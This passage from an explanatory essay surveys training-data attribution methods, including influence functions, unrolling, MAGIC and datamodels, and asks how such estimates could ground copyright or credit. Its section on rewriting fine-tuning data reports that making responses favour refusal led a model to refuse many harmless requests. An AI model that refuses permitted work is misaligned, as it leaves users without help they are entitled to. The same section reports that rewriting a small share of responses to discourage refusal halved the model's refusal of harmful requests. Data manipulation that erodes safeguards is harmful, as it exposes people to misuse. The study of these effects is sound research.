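Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the formula is a good estimate of something other than the result of retraining. They call this quantity the proximal Bregman response. Start from the finished weights θₛ, whether or not training has reached a minimum, and find the new weights that minimise

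average of D(new prediction, finished model's prediction) − ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from θₛ)²

The average runs over all the training examples. The Bregman divergence, D, is the increase in loss from the old prediction to the new one, minus the increase predicted by the slope of the loss at the old prediction. With squared error, D is the squared difference between the two predictions. The first term therefore discourages changes to the model's predictions on its training data. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and setting ε = 1/n corresponds to deleting z. The third term keeps the weights close to their old values, and λ is the damping constant.

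With no damping, we can estimate the effect of deleting 9 from the mean of 2, 4 and 9 by minimising (θ − 5)² − (1/3)(θ − 9)². The minimum is at θ = 3, exactly the mean of 2 and 4. With damping of λ = 2, the prediction would fall only from 5 to 4.2.

The two quantities also differ if training stops early. Suppose the model predicts 4.5 when training stops, and we want the effect of the number 4. Continuing to train without 4 raises the prediction to 5.5. But half of that rise comes from the extra training alone, since further training on all three numbers would have raised the prediction to 5. The proximal Bregman response treats 4.5 as if it were the optimum and gives 4.75.

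Bae and colleagues separate five sources of disagreement between the formula and retraining from scratch:

- **Warm start.** The formula describes a change from the finished weights, and a network that starts again from its initial weights may settle somewhere else.
- **Proximity.** Damping penalises movement away from the finished weights, which ordinary retraining doesn't do.
- **Non-convergence.** Retraining can include the effect of training for longer.
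- **Linearization.** The formula extrapolates in a straight line, as with the mean.
- **Solver error.** Iterative methods only approximate the product with the inverse curvature.

The first three are differences between the questions, and only the last two, linearization and solver error, are errors in answering the one the formula addresses. Across tasks that included regression, image classification and a small language model, the first three accounted for most of the disagreement. The last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

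For each of five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training images, one at a time. They then correlated the estimated changes in test loss with the results of retraining and with the proximal Bregman response.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Continued from finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
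| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is impressive, although the rank correlations were lower, with a minimum of 0.52 for LeNet. The other columns are weaker evidence than they seem. With only 20 deletions, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation beyond ±0.44 about once in 20 comparisons. Single retraining runs are also noisy, so a weak but real relationship might not show up in these figures.

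### Is this still a question about absence?

The proximal Bregman response describes a counterfactual in which the model trains on the page as usual and is then changed so that its loss on that page goes up while its other predictions stay as close as possible to what they were. This differs from Lewis's closest world, where the page disappears just before training and everything afterwards happens without it.

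This matters when an example prepared the model for later learning, like the page that taught it to recognise Polish place names. The finished model's predictions on later pages already benefit from that page, and the first term of the objective penalises changes to those predictions. Grosse and colleagues accept this limitation in their own estimates for language models. They expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) or a wholesale reorganisation of what a network has learned.

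Bae and colleagues reply that the usual applications don't depend on exact retraining. A search for mislabelled images, for instance, only has to rank those images near the top of a list. This is a fair defence of using the formula for search. But the claim that a model would not have given an answer without a particular page requires evidence of how the model would have answered if trained without that page, and a close match to the proximal Bregman response doesn't provide it.

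### Following an example through the training run

Another family of methods, called unrolling, uses the training run to estimate how a small change at one step carries through all later steps. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* uses unrolling to estimate the effect of removing an example from the one step where it appears, while keeping the initial weights and all other batches the same.

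Suppose a model starts by predicting 0, and each training step moves its prediction halfway to the next number. After 2, 4 and 9, it predicts 1, then 2.5, then 5.75. Without the 2, it would predict 0, then 2, then 5.5, so the effect of the 2 on the final prediction is 0.25. The 2 moved the prediction by 1 at first, and each of the two later steps halved that difference. An example's effect therefore depends on the order. The 9 has an effect of 3.25 when it comes last, but only 1.125 if the order is 9, 4, 2.

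In a network, the estimated change in the final test loss from removing z at step s is

η × ∇L(test, final weights)ᵀ × [product over later steps of (I − ηₖHₖ)] × ∇L(z, weights at step s)

The last factor, multiplied by the learning rate η, is the change that z made to the weights. Each factor in the square brackets determines how much of that change survives one later step, where ηₖ is the learning rate and Hₖ is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. The identity matrix I leaves a change as it is. The calculation is exact in the halving example, where each factor is 0.5, but approximate in a network, because removing z also changes the curvature at later steps.

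The influence function gives two identical examples the same score wherever they appear in training, but unrolling can give them different scores. An early example loses most of its influence if many later examples resemble it. In the paper's example, a text on quantum computing matters less if similar texts follow it and more if it remains one of the few on the subject.

The researchers tested the method by retraining a small network on handwritten digits, removing an image from either the last of three passes through the data or all three. In both cases, the method's estimates had a high rank correlation with the measured effects, while the influence function's estimates had a very weak one. The retraining runs used the same batches in the same order, so the results are good evidence about effects within one run, though only for a small network.

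In a language model with 410 million parameters, the same method estimated high influence for texts seen at the very start of training, low influence over a long middle stretch, and rising influence towards the end. When the researchers carefully selected training texts only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, the result was almost as good as selecting them throughout. The estimates for individual texts are less certain than the broad pattern, because the formula is for plain gradient descent and the model was trained with Adam, a common method that rescales each update.

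*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes most of the approximation. It fixes every random choice in a training run, so that the final measurement depends only on the weight given to each example. It then works backwards through the run to calculate the exact derivative of the measurement with respect to every example's weight. Setting an example's weight to zero in every step corresponds to a model that never learned from that example, with the rest of the run unchanged. This is much closer to Lewis's question than the proximal Bregman response is.

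They tested the predictions by dropping random 1% portions of the data and retraining. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The predicted losses were also about the right size, which rank correlation doesn't measure.

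An exact derivative still doesn't give the exact effect of deletion. Deleting 9 from 2, 4 and 9 lowers the mean by 2, but the derivative would predict a fall of 1.33, as the influence function does. Accuracy also declined as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%.

Compute is a further limit. Attributing one test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each new test example requires a new calculation. That is little compared with retraining the model for every training example, but a lot for a chatbot that gives many answers.

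The method also needs a training procedure in which small changes in the weights of examples have predictable results. Many standard procedures don't behave this way and need adjusting first. One workaround is to treat the network after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute any of the model's behaviour to the examples' use before that point.

### Datamodels and tests on random subsets

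A datamodel predicts a model's behaviour directly from the list of its training examples. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) uses a linear version, in which each training example has a fixed score for a given test example, and the predicted loss is the sum of the scores of the examples included. The scores can come from training many models on different subsets, or from an influence formula that avoids most of that training.

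The usual test of such predictions is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on one test example.
3. Predict each loss by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, and average it over many test examples.

A perfect datamodel would have an LDS of 1, and one with no predictive value would have an LDS of about 0. The figures for MAGIC above are LDS values for subsets with 99% of the data. LDS values are usually much lower. Khaddaj and colleagues reached about 0.21 on ImageNet with TRAK, a method based on influence functions. They reached almost the same value, 0.19, when they calculated the attribution scores with a network a thousand times smaller. Part of the shortfall from 1 comes from randomness in training,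 which no attribution score could predict.

Redundancy limits any method that only adds up scores for individual texts. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) therefore subtracts a penalty when a subset contains many similar texts. In tests on a 50-million-parameter language model, its average LDS was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for TracIn and 0.118 for TRAK. The gain comes partly from not assuming that each text makes a fixed contribution, so the better predictions for groups don't provide a simple score for each text.

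A high LDS doesn't establish accuracy for single examples, because a few large effects can dominate the test. Suppose ten of 50,000 examples each raise a measurement by 1, each of the others raises or lowers it by 0.001, and the effects add up. A method scores the ten correctly but picks the sign of every other score at random. Its LDS on random halves of the data would be about 0.96, because the ranking depends almost entirely on how many of the ten each half contains. Yet its scores for the other 49,990 examples don't show whether each one raises or lowers the measurement.

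Redundant examples cause a second problem. When either of two identical examples is enough to produce an answer, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but the best linear datamodel fitted to random halves of the training set gives each its Banzhaf value of 0.5. The datamodel's predictions still correlate at 0.82 with the actual results.

This second problem is smaller when the subsets leave out only 1% of the data, because most substitutes are still present. But 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and the test measures their combined effect. In the GPT2-small experiment, which removed passages one at a time, the estimates from the better of two methods had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the measured effects.

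Yu and colleagues distinguish LDS from retrieval tests, which check whether a method ranks known supporting documents first. Retrieval tests are easier to run on large models because they need no retraining. But a method can find ten documents that state a fact even if deleting any one of them would not change the model's behaviour, so passing a retrieval test doesn't establish a leave-one-out effect either.

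### Estimates in large language models

Grosse and colleagues made influence functions computationally feasible for large language models by simplifying the curvature calculation. Their method, EK-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its curvature with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other how the loss responds to its outputs. It then corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction.

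Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response, in small networks and in a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC agreed with it about as well as a much slower iterative method did, and better than a calculation without curvature. They didn't compare the estimates with retraining, and they say they don't address how well the proximal Bregman response captures the aspects of training they want to understand. So the findings for larger models are estimates of influence that haven't been checked directly against training without a given text.

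Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread unevenly over many texts. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of the texts they searched accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the largest scores roughly followed a power law, so very large scores were rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The percentages leave out negative influence, and the researchers call them a very crude measure.

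Even the largest scores were modest. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the text would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7, while a score of 0.1 means an increase of about 11%. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight answers they plotted had a text with a score above 1. They conclude that the model learned these answers from many texts combined. If the estimates are roughly right, removing any one text would slightly change the probability of such an answer but seldom make it disappear.

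A text had significant estimated influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the estimated influence fell almost to zero. A text that states the same fact in the opposite order could therefore rank far down the list.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates by trying to change how often four language models, with one to seven billion parameters, decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by estimated influence on this behaviour, and took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They then fine-tuned the models again after deleting these examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. For comparison, they did the same with random examples. All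 the runs used the same order of data.

Deleting or doubling examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights didn't produce a steady increase or decrease either. Keeping the questions but rewriting the responses changed the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did.

They found a similar contrast when they studied the largest model's refusals of harmful requests. The table shows its scores on HarmBench, a collection of such requests, where higher is better. The model trained on unmodified data scored 0.841.

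| Change to 2.5% of the data | Examples estimated to help most | Examples estimated to hurt most | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite responses to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite responses to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples estimated to help most lowered the score less than deleting random ones, and doubling the weight of these selected examples lowered it slightly. Rewriting them to discourage refusal halved it. Their advantage over random examples nearly disappeared on another set of harmful requests, where the same rewriting lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 for the selected examples and to 0.346 for random ones. Rewriting the selected examples to encourage refusal also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

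Influence functions are supposed to predict the effect of changing an example's weight. Deletion and doubling both change it, so the weak results for them are more direct evidence against influence functions than the strong results for rewriting are in their favour. The test doesn't settle how accurate influence functions are for single examples, because it changed thousands at once and the model may have learned from the remaining data what it would have learned from the deleted examples.

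The success of rewriting makes sense if the formula finds questions close to the behaviour being studied. One selected example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response was that a fictional character doesn't have one. Deleting such an example removes a lesson that the model may already have learned or can learn from other examples, while rewriting it teaches the model the opposite.

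A training example can have almost no leave-one-out effect even though different content in its place would have changed the outcome a great deal. The same is true of the major's order in Lewis's story of the advancing soldiers, who would have advanced without it but would have obeyed a different order from him.

The choice of method can therefore change which data seem to matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view of data influence. It also points out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods have failed to.

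## From degrees to yes-or-no judgments of credit and ownership

A court must decide whether an output infringes copyright, and an author must decide whether to cite a source. A leave-one-out effect of 0.02 doesn't settle either question. A company paying royalties can use numbers, but it needs shares that add up to the money available, and leave-one-out effects can add up to zero or less. Turning an effect into a verdict or a share requires a threshold, a baseline and a rule for joint contributions.

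### What has to be added to an effect

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) define the simplest kind of threshold in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Each source gets a score, and every source that scores at least α counts as an attribution. The definition does not specify α. If α is 0.2 and three pages have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.19, the first two get credit and the third does not, although a few more training runs could easily reverse the order of the last two.

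A threshold can also depend on rank. In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) propose royalties for AI-generated music based on estimated leave-one-out effects. They simulated how payments for 500 generated pieces would be divided among 28,000 training pieces. For each generated piece, only the K training pieces with the highest scores received money. The table shows how much of the total went to the best-paid 1% of training pieces.

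| K | Equal shares | Shares proportional to score | Shares weighted by 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 14.7% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 13.7% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% |

The scores are the same throughout, so the differences come only from the payment rule. Deng and colleagues describe the rule as something a platform can adjust to make the distribution more concentrated or more equal. A platform that uses a rank threshold always pays someone, even if every piece had a negligible effect.

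The baseline is the alternative training set that the real one is compared with. Deleting a novel might leave reviews and fan pages that quote it, and the model could still learn much of the novel from them. Whether to delete those too depends on whether the question is about the file or about what the novelist wrote.

A rule for joint contributions is necessary because the leave-one-out effects of individual examples can miss them or count them twice. Suppose that either novel A or novel B would be enough for a model to write a certain passage, and that nothing else in the training set would be. As with the two identical cats, each novel has a leave-one-out effect of zero. If the model needs both novels, removing either one removes the whole effect, so their leave-one-out effects add up to twice the total. Shapley values give each novel half of the total in both cases.

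### Outputs that a model couldn't produce without a work

Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose a new criterion for infringement, which they intend as a complement to existing law. They represent creative works as points in a space. A generator g takes a corpus C of existing works and returns g(C), the set of everything it can produce from them. An output infringes on a work c if

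the output is in g(C) but not in g(C without c)

An output is permissible if it doesn't infringe on any work in the corpus. This is Lewis's test with "could be produced" in place of "occurred". The test also covers a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, because the output may depend on a work in the original model's training set.

Suppose the generator can blend existing works, and the corpus has one work at 0 on a line and one at 1. An output at 0.5 requires both works, so it infringes on both. If someone then publishes a work at 0.5, the same output becomes permissible, because the generator can produce it either by copying the new work or by blending the old ones, and no single work is required. Liang and Lu prove that adding a previously infringing output to the corpus always enlarges the set of permissible outputs. Imitations of an author's work can therefore destroy the author's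 claim, and Liang and Lu acknowledge that few creators could defend a claim once enough generated works were on the market.

The criterion gives neither novelist a claim to the passage that either novel alone makes possible. But Liang and Lu also allow claims by groups, and the novelists have a claim together because the model couldn't produce the passage if both books were removed from its training data. Liang and Lu show that a group can have claims that none of its members has alone. Oddly, a publisher who owns both novels has a claim but loses it by selling one of them, although the model and its output stay the same. The group version also doesn't determine how to divide any damages between the novelists.

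Liang and Lu's main theorem is that if very unusual works are exponentially rare, the share of producible outputs that are permissible approaches 100% as the corpus grows, much as single sources lost their influence in the experiments on image generators. If works that go far beyond anything earlier keep appearing, some outputs still depend on a single work. They suggest that protection might therefore last longer in avant-garde art than in genre fiction.

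The theory assumes that adding a work never makes an output impossible, so it can't account for examples with negative effects. It also treats "can produce" as a yes-or-no matter. Unless the sampling program rules out unlikely tokens, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so taken literally no text would infringe on anything. A court would have to choose a minimum probability. Suppose a passage has a probability of one in a million with a novel in the training set and one in a billion without it. The passage infringes if the minimum is one in a hundred million, but not if it is one in a hundred thousand, because the model then counts as unable to produce the passage with or without the novel.

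Liang and Lu accept that retraining without each disputed work is usually infeasible. They suggest using influence functions, making the trained model forget the work, or comparing separately developed models. If models trained without the plaintiff's novel write similar passages, the novel probably wasn't essential. This comparison doesn't require access to the defendant's model, but the other models may differ from it in many ways besides the missing novel.

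### Credit for whatever makes a difference

Another proposal concerns credit instead of infringement. Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, start from the principle that someone who doesn't acknowledge an earlier work should have been able to produce the new one without knowing of it. They study algorithms that return both an output and a list of the examples they credit. Such an algorithm M is a counterfactual credit attributor if, for every data set S and every example i in it, either M always credits i or

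M(S), given that i gets no credit ≈ M(S without i)

As in differential privacy, ≈ means that the probabilities on the two sides differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. An algorithm that never credits anything therefore satisfies the definition only if it is differentially private. An algorithm that credits everything satisfies it trivially, so the aim is to satisfy it with a short list of credits.

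Here ε and δ are the threshold. In the earlier example, a page raises the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.60 to 0.62, so the probability of all other answers falls from 0.40 to 0.38. The larger of the two ratios is 0.40/0.38, or about 1.053. If δ is 0, the page can go without credit only if ε is at least 0.051.

A support vector machine can satisfy the definition exactly, with ε and δ both equal to 0. It separates two classes with the line that leaves the widest gap between them, and only the points nearest that line determine its position. If the algorithm credits those points, removing any other point changes nothing. Livni and colleagues prove that such exact credit is possible for every yes-or-no classification task that is learnable in the standard theoretical sense. The number of credited examples grows only logarithmically with the size of the training set.

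If the algorithm has only novel A, removing it would lose the passage, so the algorithm has to credit A. The same goes for novel B. If the algorithm has both, crediting neither breaks the rule, because without A it would write the same passage but credit B, and the rule compares the lists of credits as well as the texts. Crediting only A is allowed, since removing B would then change neither the passage nor the list, and crediting only B is allowed for the same reason. The rule therefore guarantees credit to at least one novelist, but which one could depend on which file comes first.

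| Rule | Either novel is enough | Both novels are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect above a threshold | neither | both |
| Liang and Lu, separate claims | neither | both |
| Liang and Lu, joint claim | the pair | the pair |
| Livni and colleagues | at least one | both |
| Shapley values | half each | half each |

### Barriers for models that write token by token

Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, examine whether language models could satisfy this definition. Applying the definition to training would produce one fixed list of credits for the whole model, but people usually want credits for a particular answer. Cohen and Zhang therefore study documents that a finished model consults while answering, such as search results. They leave the problem of crediting training data for individual answers to future work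 and expect it to be harder.

An obvious approach is to make every token satisfy the definition and combine the credits. Differential privacy allows this, because guarantees for single steps add up to a weaker guarantee for the whole text. Cohen and Zhang prove that counterfactual credit attribution doesn't, using a model that writes two letters and may have one document to consult:

- The first letter is "a" with probability p and otherwise "b". The document makes no difference and gets no credit.
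- After "a", the model with the document writes "a" and credits the document half the time, and writes "b" without credit the other half. The model without the document always writes "b".
- After "b", the model always writes "a". It credits the document if it has one.

Each step satisfies the definition exactly, with ε and δ both 0. If p is 0.01, these are the results for the whole text:

| Text | Probability with the document | Credit | Probability without the document |
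|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5% | yes | 0% |
| ab | 0.5% | no | 1% |
| ba | 99% | yes | 99% |

Every uncredited text is "ab", but the model without the document writes "ab" only 1% of the time. For any ε and any δ below 1, a small enough p makes this gap larger than they allow. Most of the gap comes from the needless credit for "ba", which is equally likely with and without the document. Without that credit, "ab" would make up about 0.5% of uncredited texts, within a factor of two of the correct 1%. But the definition permits needless credit at each step.

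They also consider adding credits to an existing model without changing the probabilities of its texts or crediting more often than necessary. When δ is 0, the number of model queries this requires can nearly double with each extra token. Their proof uses a document that matters only after one secret sequence of tokens, which is as hard to find as a password. This is a worst case, and it assumes that the algorithm can only query the model, not inspect it.

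In the same construction, suppose a model writes random strings of 21 zeros and ones, and a document halves the probability of one particular string, from about one in two million to one in four million. With ε and δ both 0, the algorithm has to credit this document in half of all its outputs. The document makes that string too rare, and the algorithm can restore its original share among the uncredited outputs only by crediting the document for other strings. This happens because the definition compares probabilities by their ratio, which can be large even for events that almost never happen. Cohen and Zhang question whether a definition with this result is appropriate for credit, but they leave open whether a positive δ would avoid it.

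### Music that sounds alike

All these proposals base credit on causal effects, while copyright disputes usually depend on resemblance. Deng and colleagues tested whether the two agree. They fine-tuned a music model on 28,000 transcribed passages of pop songs and had it continue 500 other passages. They calculated a linear datamodeling score (LDS) for each attribution method by retraining the model without random subsets of the training set and measuring how likely each retrained model was to produce the same continuations.

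| Method | What it measures | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | estimated effect | 0.410 |
| TRAK | estimated effect | 0.366 |
| PMI | share of matching notes in the melodies | 0.068 |
| MERT | similarity according to an audio model | 0.016 |
| CLAP | similarity according to another audio model | 0.014 |

Similarity barely predicted the effect of removing music from the training data. But it was well above average for the few training pieces with the highest estimated effects, and somewhat above average for those with the most negative estimated effects, which made the generated music less likely. This partly explains the low correlations, because a similarity score has no sign, so it could predict the size of an effect but not its direction.

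Fifteen students rated how similar generated pieces sounded to training pieces, on a scale from 1 to 5, as a check on the MERT similarity scores. Their ratings followed the MERT scores and were also higher at both ends of the ranking by estimated effect.

Deng and colleagues also identified "hidden influencers", training pieces that sound unlike the generated music but have a large estimated effect on it. Retraining without a group of them made a generated piece significantly less likely. A royalty based on similarity would pay their creators little. But the retraining tests removed songs in groups, so they don't show what any single song would earn for its own effect. The model had also learned from other music before fine-tuning, and the experiment attributes nothing to that music.

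### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

A similar gap exists between the texts that state a fact and those that most affect a language model's answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages, then searched all of them for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They compared their own method, TrackStar, which ranks passages by estimated influence, with BM25, an ordinary keyword search, and Gecko, which compares the meanings of texts.

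To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then averaged this change over each method's ten top-ranked passages.

| Method | Facts stated by a top-ten passage | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
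| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

In a separate search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state each fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, while the sentences TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90.

The model seems to have learned a pattern or an association from many influential passages instead of the fact. The top passage for the answer that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney was about Gerlaw City being named after Robert Gerlaw. The top passage for the answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes on Ethiopian human rights. Other influential passages were noise, such as a podcast announcement for a question about Cadillac.

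Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With larger models and longer training, TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact. The researchers suggest that more capable models rely more on such passages. The results above are for the largest model, though, so the gap didn't close.

Taking an extra training step on a passage differs from removing it from the training data. If the model learned a fact from the passage early on, the extra step may change the model little at the end, so this test can understate the passage's importance. The test also resembles TrackStar's calculation, since both depend on how the finished model responds to a small update. The results are therefore good evidence that influence and factual support differ, but they don't show which passages the model could have done without.

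### What credit should follow

The case for causal effect starts with works that current law doesn't protect. Liang and Lu give the example of a short text by ChatGPT-5.2 that recognisably imitates Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* but copies no passage from it. Copyright doesn't cover style, but critics of the law point out that style is often what readers pay for, and that close imitations can reduce demand for the original. Deng and colleagues make an economic argument based on the hidden influencers. If musicians whose work improves a model earn nothing, they may stop contributing, and later models will suffer.

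Copyright law also has a causal element. Livni and colleagues quote a US Supreme Court opinion about two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems are original because neither poet copied. A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar, and evidence about training could help show access.

Defenders of resemblance reply that copyright deliberately leaves ideas, facts and styles free to use. A causal test could give authors control over broad areas of creative work and discourage others from building on it. Many texts in a training set may affect how a model writes dialogue, but few people would say that their authors own the dialogue. Judging similarity requires only the two works, while estimating an effect requires access to the model and its training data. Judgments of similarity are subjective,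 though, and often depend on expert witnesses.

Resemblance, in the broader sense of factual support, is also the better basis for citations that help readers check an answer. The passage about Gerlaw City may have influenced the answer about Disneyland, but it's no use as a reference. Worledge and colleagues argue that some applications require both kinds of attribution. A lawyer using a model to draft a document has to know whether the draft complies with local law and which earlier documents it borrows from.

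Credit or payment can also be based on use alone. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, define attribution broadly as acknowledging that a model used a work in some way. They note that a blanket licence can meet some financial goals without tracing individual outputs, but a writer can't build a reputation as an expert unless readers learn the writer's name. They want creators, users and companies to negotiate separate rules for each field.

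Large payments based on use already exist. Deng and colleagues cite the $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and book authors, in a case about training on pirated books. They object that one-off payments, unlike royalties, don't grow with a platform's revenue. But paying for use avoids the problem of substitutes, because a licence fee would pay the writers of both novel A and novel B even though the model could have written the passage with only one of the two novels.
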